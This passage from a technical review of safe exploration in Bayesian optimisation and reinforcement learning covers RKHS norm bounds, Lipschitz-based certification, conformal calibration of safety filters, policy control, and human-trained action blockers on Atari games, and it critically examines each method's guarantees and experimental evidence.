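Choosing a very high number to be cautious doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell whether 10 or 1,000 is high for a given machine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Measurements give only a lower bound, as in the example with two settings, because the function may have a spike that no query has hit. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) confirms that finite data can in general only underestimate the norm. The assumption is still in use. For example, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*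 (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the system's unknown dynamics.

### How often the guarantee fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether intervals with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points for each function. On average, the intervals failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others.

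An interval that fails in a place the learner never visits does no harm, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. For comparison, they built Real-β-SafeOpt, which follows the same procedure but calculates β from a valid proof:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

Here B is the assumed bound on the norm, R is a bound on the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, K is the matrix of kernel values among the queried points, and δ is the permitted probability of failure, set at 1%. The software can calculate the second term from the queries made so far, but β is never smaller than B, however good the data are.

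Each method made 20 queries per run, with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions whose true norm was 10. The last column shows how far the final recommendation was above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
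| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 had a violation, but on the worst function more than one in four did. The worst function matters because an engineer doesn't know in advance what kind of function the machine has. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was still below the permitted 1%, but the rate on one function was 13%, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function.

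With the correct norm, there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the norm raised that share to two-thirds. Real-β-SafeOpt also had violations when the GP's length scale was four times too long, because a bound on the norm is valid only for a particular kernel.

These rates show that β = 2 can fail even when the kernel and the Lipschitz constant are right. They don't predict how often a real robot would fail, because the functions were artificial.

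### Certifying from slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is Fiedler and colleagues' way to avoid the norm. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and measurement noise that never exceeds E. A query at x that returns y then certifies every candidate x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is SafeOpt's rule for extending the safe set, with the same threshold h but y − E in place of the GP's lower bound. If L and E are correct, every certified candidate is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

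The GP now only helps choose among certified candidates. A poor kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, and the engineer can adjust β freely, even during a run.

LoSBO's zero violations in the table follow from the proof, because the experimenters gave it valid values of L and E. They also tested it with the wrong kernel and the wrong length scale, but not with a value of L that was too small. The table is more informative about performance: LoSBO achieved 90.9% of the best possible margin, compared with 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to LoSBO's use of β = 2, which makes exploration bolder without affecting safety.

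SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable candidate doesn't carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would explore badly on some functions, though they saw no such case. Noise can also cause false alarms, because a safe candidate just above the threshold may measure below it and trigger an emergency stop. Setting E to twice the largest possible noise prevents this but shortens each step.

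LoSBO still has to check a finite list of candidates, but a variant called LoS-GP-UCB does not. Each query shows that a ball around it is safe, so the variant searches each ball for the point with the highest upper confidence bound. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. It was also tested on a function of ten variables, where a grid would be impractical.

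### Whether a slope is easier to know

A Lipschitz constant at least has a meaning engineers can discuss, such as the most a motor's temperature can rise per extra ampere. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and say practitioners must judge case by case whether the assumption is sound. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding an upper bound is not trivial, though they cite one study that used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller.

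Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that engineers usually don't know the Lipschitz constant or the noise bound either. Estimating the constant from data requires queries, which must be safe even before the constant is known.

The slope may also be steepest at the edge of the safe region, where the filter relies on the bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a factor *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With *a* = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The slope around a safe starting point is therefore a poor guide to the slope at the edge of stability, and a constant large enough to cover that edge would let the filter certify almost nothing. For a system like this, a Lipschitz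 bound may be no easier to get right than a bound on the norm, even though it is easier to reason about.

### Estimating the norm

PACSBO and its 2025 successor keep the norm but estimate it as the data come in. In the later version, each round works as follows:

1. The software calculates the norm of the GP's mean, which tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate.
2. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, uses this sequence of values to predict the true norm.
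3. The software generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and calculates the norm of each.
4. It sets B to one of the largest of these norms, ignoring at most the top 80 or so, and never goes below the network's prediction.

If the assumptions hold, we can be 99% confident that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee depends only on the random functions, and the network just adds caution.

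The new assumption is that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. PACSBO had assumed that the random functions' average norm was at least as large as the true function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is a prior belief about the function, since nobody can sample from the process that produced the real machine. If the true function has a sharp feature that the random functions almost never have, all 1,000 of their norms could be too small.

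In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, well within the guarantee. But the test functions were similar in form to the random functions, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a machine that breaks the assumption. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the safety constraint when the norm was set to 1 and missed the optimum when it was set to 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum.

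The team also trained controllers for six simulated systems, then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. The new method improved all six controllers without a violation. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when given a small norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when given a large one. Part of the new method's advantage comes from estimating separate norms in small regions around past queries, where the function may be much smoother than elsewhere. These smaller regions also allow a finer grid, which helped on the two systems with the most settings. All experiments over 30 rounds on a real pendulum were safe.

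### Sampling the noise

The formula for β also assumes that large measurement errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Radar and laser sensors can break this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes instead that the software can draw samples from the noise distribution, whatever its shape. At each query, the software draws a batch of noise values and uses the largest as the noise limit. With one measured function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 samples at the first query and 171 at the 200th.

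This replaces only the noise assumption. The method still needs a known RKHS norm, and the team set it to 1 in every experiment, including one on a simulated robot arm whose true norm was unknown. The arm completed 200 rounds without a violation, but that test assumed ordinary Gaussian noise.

The evidence on unusual noise comes from a single artificial example, in which the standard method produced violations and the new one did not. The comparison was hardly fair, because the standard method assumed a noise scale of 0.00001, whereas the real noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a setting of 1. The wrong scale could explain the violations as well as the wrong distribution shape could.

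The proof also seems to have a gap. It shows that the noise limit holds at each query with at least 90% probability, but then relies on all the limits holding together with that probability, which is a much stronger claim over 200 queries. The practical effect may be small, because β depends on the combined size of all the errors, and one unusually large error rarely exceeds the total allowance.

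### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. Instead, the engineer chooses a set of building blocks and a distribution for their weights, which together generate plausible functions. The software draws many such functions and adjusts each to fit the data, allowing for noise. The lowest and highest values of these functions at each candidate become its bounds, and the filter admits the candidate if the lower bound is above the threshold. The building blocks can include sudden jumps, which a standard GP represents poorly.

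For a grid of 1,000 candidates, the classical theory requires 21,338 sampled functions for 99.9% confidence that the bounds contain the true function with at least 90% probability. Most of these functions never touch the upper or lower bound at any candidate. A newer theory counts only the functions that touch a bound, and in this example it required 674 sampled functions, of which 28 determined the bounds.

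The new guarantee depends on the true function being a draw from the engineer's generator. This assumption is stronger than SafeOpt's in one respect, because SafeOpt's guarantee, given a correct norm, covers even the worst function with that norm. The new guarantee is an average over functions, so it can hold overall while failing badly for the machine in the laboratory. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong generator to future work.

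The guarantee also applies to each round separately. If every round carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of completing 20 rounds without a violation would be 12%. Still, the method made no unsafe query in 30 rounds on an artificial function or in 20 rounds on a real pendulum. But the artificial function came from the generator the method assumes, and one short run on one pendulum can't show how often the method would fail on others.

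### Constraints that nobody observes

In all these methods, a query at least returns a measurement of the constraint, but this isn't always possible. For example, a doctor testing a new blood-pressure drug may require that it work nearly as well for each patient as the standard drug would have. Each patient takes only one of the drugs, so nobody sees how well the other would have worked.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, replace the missing result with a cautious estimate. The constraint becomes

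q = Y_new − U + ω ≥ 0

where Y_new is the measured benefit of the new drug, ω is the tolerated shortfall, and U is an upper bound on the benefit of the standard drug. To calculate U, a model predicts that benefit, and conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out patients, adds a margin. The true benefit then exceeds U with a probability of at most ε.

Suppose the model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the margin is 3 and the tolerance is 2. A new drug that lowers it by 14 points passes, with q = 3. One that lowers it by 10 points counts as a violation, with q = −1, even if the standard drug would not have lowered it any further.

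The learner aims for a limited violation rate α, not for zero violations. Some real violations go unnoticed because U is too low, so it has to aim for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

For α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. If the constraint contains four such estimates, the target falls to about 1%, which leaves little room to explore.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film recommendations, where the learner had to suggest less popular films without lowering users' ratings too much. They set α at 10% and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. Apparent violations stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the limit.

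When the tolerance is small or the predictions are poor, the learner often falls back on the standard option. This is safe but teaches the learner little about new options.

The main risk is that the held-out patients differ from those in the trial. If the held-out patients came from a hospital with younger patients, the software can give more weight to the older ones, but the margin is reliable only if the weights are right. In tests on artificial data, wrong weights pushed violations above the permitted rate. If the population changes gradually, Avery and colleagues suggest using the standard treatment at every other step, which keeps the calibration data current but takes up half the queries.

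A wrong margin is also harder to notice here than a wrong β. If SafeOpt certifies an unsafe setting, the next measurement can reveal the mistake. But when U is too low, the trial records an acceptable result for a patient who would have done better on the standard drug, and that patient's data doesn't show the error.

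## Setting the filter's threshold from data

Conformal calibration, which provided the safety margin in the blood-pressure example, can also set the threshold τ for any filter that gives each candidate a risk score and refuses those scoring τ or higher. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities and can come from a GP, a neural network or a rule of thumb.

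### A threshold from known failures

The method takes n unacceptable examples that played no part in training the acceptability model. To limit the false acceptance rate to δ, the software does the following:

1. It scores the n examples and sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
2. It calculates k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It sets τ to the k-th smallest score. If k is 0, no such score exists and the filter has to refuse every candidate.

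With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, k is 5, so τ is the fifth-lowest score. If nothing sets a new unacceptable candidate apart from the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. The filter accepts the candidate only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/100. In general, this probability is k/(n + 1), which is never more than δ.

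A bad acceptability model therefore leads to more false refusals, not more false acceptances. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a warning system for a robot gripper. A neural network predicted whether each attempt to pick up a computer-generated object would succeed. With δ at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the successes. With δ at 10%, it missed 10% of the failures and gave false alarms on 4% of the successes. When the team replaced the network's scores with random numbers, the missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system gave false alarms on 90–95% of the successes.

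The limit δ applies to the share of unacceptable candidates that the filter admits, which differs from the share of queries that turn out to be violations. In the perovskite search, 1,165 of the 1,276 combinations were unstable, so a filter with δ = 5% would admit about 58 of them. Even if it also admitted all 111 stable combinations, 34% of the admitted candidates would be unstable. Reducing that share to 5% would require a δ of about 0.5%, and a lower δ requires more examples.

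### Rare and severe harms

Since k must be at least 1, the method needs n ≥ 1/δ − 1 unacceptable examples. That is 19 for a limit of 5%, 199 for 0.5% and 999 for 0.1%.

This requirement also applies to more sophisticated rules that use only the order of the scores. Luo and colleagues proved that any such rule with the same guarantee must refuse at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of the acceptable candidates. With n = 99 examples and a limit of δ = 0.1%, the rule must refuse at least 90% of them.

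A chemistry laboratory can collect 999 failed syntheses to calibrate a filter, but collecting that many examples is unacceptable when each one is a fatal accident. Rare harms also take many queries to observe. If one random query in 10,000 caused a certain harm, observing it 999 times would take about ten million queries. The filter is therefore hardest to calibrate for rare and severe harms, where a false acceptance matters most.

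Researchers can reduce the difficulty by deliberately searching for unacceptable examples, for instance in accident records. Acceptable examples don't enter the calculation, so the data need not contain the two kinds in realistic proportions. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from driving data, the results changed little. But the unacceptable examples must still resemble those the filter will screen.

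Another option is to calibrate on a milder event that happens more often. In the driving tests, a situation counted as unsafe if another road user came too close, whether or not a collision followed. One data set had 50 to 70 such situations for calibration, and the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. But the guarantee covers close approaches in general, so the system could still miss the few that end in a crash.

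### What an average leaves open

The 5% limit is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new candidates, but a laboratory usually calibrates once and then relies on the resulting τ. With 19 examples, τ is the lowest score among them. If all 19 score above the lowest-scoring tenth of unacceptable candidates, the filter will accept more than 10% of unacceptable candidates. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 examples and the same 5% limit, the chance of exceeding 10% falls to about 2.5%.

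A guarantee for the particular filter in use takes more data. Suppose an engineer tests a finished filter on 30 unacceptable candidates and it refuses them all. A filter with a true false acceptance rate of 5% would do that 21% of the time, so the test does not rule out a rate above 5%. The engineer would need 59 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

In the driving tests, on one data set with a limit of 6%, the share of missed situations had a variance of 0.0014 across 100 random splits of the data. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so the share must have been well over 6% in some splits, although Luo and colleagues call the variance very low. Part of the spread comes from the small test sets.

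A filter can also meet its average error limit while working badly for one group of candidates. If 10% of dangerous driving situations occur in rain, a system could miss half of those and none of the others and still meet a 5% limit on misses. Failures can cluster in time too. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but a company with a large fleet could have many failures at once.

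### When the learner picks the candidates

The calculation with 100 equally likely places assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new candidate is equally probable. Random draws from a single pool meet this condition, but a learner that chooses its own queries usually violates it.

A learner that seeks out uncertainty favours the candidates on which the acceptability model has the least data. If a filter with δ = 5% admits 15 of the 300 unacceptable candidates in a pool, such a learner might query those 15 first. Its first 15 queries would then all be violations, even though the filter meets its 5% limit over the whole pool.

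The learner's own past violations all come from candidates that passed an earlier filter, so their scores are lower than is typical for unacceptable candidates. A threshold calibrated on them may therefore be too strict, though it may be too loose if the learner then moves to a region where the model underestimates risk.

The damage this does varies. Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, found in simulations that a calibrated system for heading off failures got worse fairly gradually when exchangeability did not hold. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) lets the learner choose which calibration examples to have labelled, and the guarantee holds whenever the learner stops. But the paper mostly assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and leaves other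 cases to future work.

A more general method weights past examples by how likely the learner would be to choose them now. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal methods can in theory handle any data distribution, including one that the learner keeps changing. The fully general calculation is far too slow to use, so they derived faster versions for particular kinds of change.

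### Adjusting caution during the run

A learner can also avoid the need for exchangeability by recalibrating after every query. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, call their version of this SAFE-BOCP. It chooses queries as SafeOpt does, from candidates whose lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) is at least zero, but it changes β as the results come in. To do so, it keeps a running score e:

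e_new = e + η(v − a)

Here v is 1 if the last query was a violation and 0 if it was not, η sets the size of the adjustments, and a is a target slightly below the permitted violation rate α. The algorithm then sets

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2)

treating any e below 0 as 0 and any e above 1 as 1. At e = 0, β is 0 and the learner trusts the GP's mean. At e = 1, β is infinite, which leaves only the safe seed.

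Suppose the learner has 50 queries, a permitted rate of 30%, η = 2 and a starting score of 0. The formula for the target then gives a = 0.276. If the first query is a violation and the next three are acceptable, the run begins like this:

| Query | Score e | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Violation |
| 2 | 1.45 | Infinite, safe seed only | Acceptable |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.6 | Acceptable |
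| 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | Acceptable |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 | |

The guarantee follows from the retreat to the safe seed. Once e reaches 1, the next query can't be a violation, so e can never rise much above 1. Since e measures violations in excess of the target, limiting e limits violations. If the learner can measure the constraint without noise, at most a share α of its queries will be violations. This holds for any constraint function and in every run, not just on average.

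SafeOpt gives a stricter guarantee, no violations with high probability, but only if the engineer knows a bound on the constraint's RKHS norm. SAFE-BOCP doesn't need that bound, only a safe seed, but it allows violations, up to 15 in this example. This allowance can't be zero, because the proof requires a to be positive, which with these settings means allowing for more than 1.5 violations over the run. SAFE-BOCP also counts every violation equally, so it is better suited to problems where a violation means a wasted experiment or a disliked film than to ones where it means a crash. Repeated queries of the seed count towards the total number of queries, which lowers the violation rate without teaching the learner much. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing about how close the learner gets to the best candidate.

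When measurements are noisy, a candidate may violate the constraint even if its reading is just above zero. The algorithm therefore counts any reading below a certain margin as a violation. For 25 queries, normally distributed noise and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The guarantee then holds with 90% probability if the engineer knows how often large errors occur or can estimate it from noise samples.

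Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on artificial functions of one variable, averaging over 1,000 runs. In one test, they gave both methods a GP with a length scale three times too long. SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below the permitted 30% over 50 queries and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by query 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by query 25, by which point more than 30% of its queries had been violations.

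When SafeOpt's assumptions held, however, it had no violations. In these runs of 20 queries, with the right kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt reached about 83% of the best value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP with a permitted violation rate of 10%. An engineer who can justify the assumptions would therefore lose very little value by choosing SafeOpt. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP reached about 87.5% and stayed within its limit, while SafeOpt found better values but had a violation rate above 10%.

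The team also tested both methods on film recommendations for ten users, with 100 suggestions each. A suggestion counted as a violation if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt, which relied on a guessed norm, missed its target of zero violations, whereas SAFE-BOCP kept to each violation rate the team chose. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its limit at every noise level. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was high, because its formula for β makes it more cautious as noise increases.

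### Staying close to a safe policy

SAFE-BOCP sets its level of caution partly from the violations it causes. A laboratory that already has a cautious method for choosing candidates can use the results from that method to decide how far a new one may depart from it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this.

In their method, a policy is a set of probabilities for choosing each candidate. The safe policy, π₀, has a violation rate that the user is willing to accept. The new policy, π₁, aims for better results, but nobody has tested whether it is safe. The *likelihood ratio* π₁(x)/π₀(x) is the factor by which the new policy makes candidate x more likely. The learner can calculate this ratio exactly because it sets both sets of probabilities itself. The procedure has five steps:

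1. The learner queries candidates chosen by the safe policy and records the violations. It uses some of the results to train the new policy and keeps the rest for calibration.
2. It limits the new policy with a bound β on the likelihood ratio. The limited policy chooses x with a probability proportional to the smaller of π₁(x) and βπ₀(x). This β has a different role from the one in a confidence interval.
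3. For each value of β, it estimates the limited policy's violation rate from the calibration data. A result counts for more if the limited policy would choose that candidate more often than the safe policy did. The learner also adds one imaginary violation, with the largest weight that any candidate could have.
4. Starting from the smallest β, it raises the bound until the estimate exceeds the permitted rate α, then keeps the last value that passed.
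5. It draws candidates from the new policy and accepts each with a probability of βπ₀(x)/π₁(x), or 1 if that is smaller. It repeats this until it accepts one, and queries that candidate. This is called *rejection sampling*.

Suppose there are three types of candidate, A, B and C. The safe policy chooses A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, while the new policy chooses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The likelihood ratios of the new policy to the safe one are 0.125, 2 and 12. Of 200 calibration queries, 160 were type A with no violations, 30 were type B with 3 violations, and 10 were type C with 5. The table shows the limited policy for five values of β and its estimated violation rate, which counts the imaginary violation.

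| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (safe policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 24.2% |
| 12 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 36.8% |

If α is 20%, the learner chooses β = 2. It then accepts every proposal of type A or B but only one in six of type C. On average, it generates two proposals for each query. The rejected proposals take computing time but require no experiments.

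The estimates for large β depend heavily on the ten queries of type C. A few different results among them could change the choice of β, and the guarantee takes this into account. The expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration result were replaced. With α = 20% and ε = 0.05, the bound is 24%.

This proof applies to exact weights, which take too long to compute once the learner has used several policies. In practice, the software assumes that all past queries came from a single mixture of those policies, and it estimates the largest weight from a sample. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the version that Prinster and colleagues tested. The guarantee also holds on average, which they consider suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population but less informative about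 any individual decision.

The safe policy must already have a violation rate of at most α. It must also have a nonzero probability of selecting each candidate that the new policy might choose, or the ratio would be infinite. A laboratory that always follows one fixed recipe would have to add some randomness before using the method.

### Tests of policy control

The first of Prinster and colleagues' three main experiments uses a related method, which calibrates a threshold instead of a policy, to filter answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI language model, answered questions from a collection of about 4,850, and another model split the answers into separate claims. The filter then removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the average share of false claims among the rest.

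A stricter threshold does not always reduce the share of false claims. If an answer has three claims, one of them false, and the filter removes a true one, the share rises from a third to a half. Earlier conformal methods relied on the assumption that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The new method starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the estimated share exceeds the limit. In 25 random splits of the data, with limits from 0.5% to 10%, it kept the share of false claims at or below the limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers, so its errors would affect the results.

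The second experiment tested policy control in active learning. The learner predicted the movement of a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of an aircraft wing section (1,503 records) or people's use of medical care (33,005 records). It started with 48 records and chose ten more, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The permitted violation rate was 20%.

None of the data sets had a real constraint, so Prinster and colleagues created one in which unusual records were more likely to be unacceptable. The learner tends to select these records because it is uncertain about them. Policy control kept the violation rate at the 20% limit on all three data sets while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without control. The team suggests that avoiding unacceptable records made learning more efficient. The test design contributed to this result, because unacceptable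 records returned noisier measurements and were therefore less informative. If they had been as informative as acceptable records, avoiding them might have slowed learning.

About ten of the first 48 records were available for calibration. With equal weights and the imaginary violation included, one violation among ten records gives an estimate of 2/11 (18%), and two give 3/11 (27%). When there is so little data, a single extra violation can make the learner return to the safe policy.

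Prinster and colleagues also applied policy control to an existing constrained Bayesian optimiser on an artificial function of two variables. The optimiser modelled the constraint with a classifier but had no setting for the violation rate. The team tried three levels of randomness in the optimiser's choices, and the violation rate exceeded 40% at all three. With policy control and a limit of 40%, the rate stayed well below the limit, and the candidates were as good or slightly better.

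The third main experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. The learner had to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible and received no useful score, much as a laboratory can't measure a protein that cells don't produce. The safe policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that a simpler search had found. Over 20 rounds of further training, the model learned to prefer higher-scoring sequences.

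Without policy control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control limited that share, and the scores still improved. When the permitted share was moderately high, above 60%, the controlled learner found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer queries. If 80% of sequences are infeasible, 100 queries give 20 useful scores, while at 60% they give 40.

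Prinster and colleagues chose the uncontrolled learner's training method because earlier work had found that it produced many infeasible sequences, which left unusually large room for improvement. The gain came at limits that still let most queries fail, so it is not evidence that a limit of 5% or 10% would speed up the search.

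## Filters learned from human judgement

In the sequence-design test, a fixed rule determined which sequences were infeasible. Many constraints have no such rule. For example, nobody can write a formula for a walking gait that feels unsafe or a manoeuvre that would make a driving instructor brake, although people recognise both. An acceptability model for such a constraint has to learn from people's answers, each of which takes someone's time.

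When queries are few, an expert can act as the filter. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes letting an expert reject or replace the optimiser's suggestions. The expert can do this in every round, or only when the model's uncertainty is high or several candidates look equally good. This is manageable in a search with 50 experiments, but not for a reinforcement learning agent that takes millions of actions.

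Experts can also be wrong. The method in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) gives an expert's preferences less weight as queries accumulate, so even deliberately bad advice does not harm the search in the long run. This suits advice about where good results lie, but a safety filter should not weaken over time, because an action that would injure someone is just as dangerous in later rounds.

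### Blocking bad actions

The most direct way to learn a person's limits is to record when that person steps in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), tried this on three Atari games, which were still a challenge for learning agents at the time. Their procedure had five steps:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game and checks each action before it takes effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
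2. The software stores every state and proposed action, along with whether the person intervened.
3. After about 4.5 hours, the game pauses while a neural network, the "blocker", learns to predict the interventions.
4. The researchers choose a threshold for the blocker's risk score. They aim for no false acceptances, even if this causes many false refusals, and relax the threshold only as far as the agent needs in order to learn the game.
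5. The blocker replaces the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. It never stops checking the agent's actions.

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Changing the action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the person needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looks wrong.

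Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but the rate fell from 5,000 to 100 deaths per million frames. An early version of the blocker had misjudged some states the agent reached, and correcting mistakes in the training labels helped lower the rate.

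The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is encouraging, but the constraint is very simple because it depends only on the height of one paddle.

### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with a simpler alternative. The baseline agent received the same penalty for catastrophic actions, but nothing blocked those actions after the initial phase of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than the agent could earn in a whole game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The baseline agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but it never stopped causing them.

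To find out why, the team counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic action after long training. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

| Still learning? | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Random draw | 0.012 |
| Yes | Most probable | 0.079 |
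| No | Random draw | 0.003 |
| No | Most probable | 0 |

The main cause was therefore continued learning rather than randomness. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of the penalty, and its network gradually changes as it trains on other experience, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. When the probability was high, the agent would soon try the action again and relearn the penalty.

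A separate blocker avoids this problem because its training ends before it takes over. Blocking also did not appear to slow the agents down, as they improved faster than the penalty-only agents and reached much higher scores.

### What the labels cost

The time a person spends supervising is the product of three numbers:

labour = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

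In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That comes to 15,936 seconds of labelling, or about 4.4 hours.

The middle number is the one that can become unmanageably large. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone this well would have taken the researchers about 110 days. The table adds two variations for comparison.

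| Case | Time per label | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Pong agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| New agent, constraint needing ten times the examples | 0.8 s | 166 | 1,200 | 44 hours |
| Careful agent | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| Careful agent, very fast labelling | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

These are 24-hour days, so the third case would fill 333 eight-hour shifts. Faster labelling can reduce the time only so far, because Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least about a tenth of a second to process an observation. Calibrating the threshold on held-out failures would add more time, since limiting false acceptances to 0.1% requires at least 999 further catastrophes, which would take 37 hours to observe even with the new agent.

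The formula also implies that learning from a reckless agent takes less human labour than learning from a careful one, provided that the person catches every catastrophic action it tries. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest deliberately seeking out catastrophes. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent nears danger or enters unfamiliar territory. But the mechanism that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, and this is much the same problem as designing the blocker.

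They also suggested using agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tested this in two small grid worlds. They trained one blocker on a planning agent's actions and another on a standard agent's, and tested both on one of the grids, Island Navigation.

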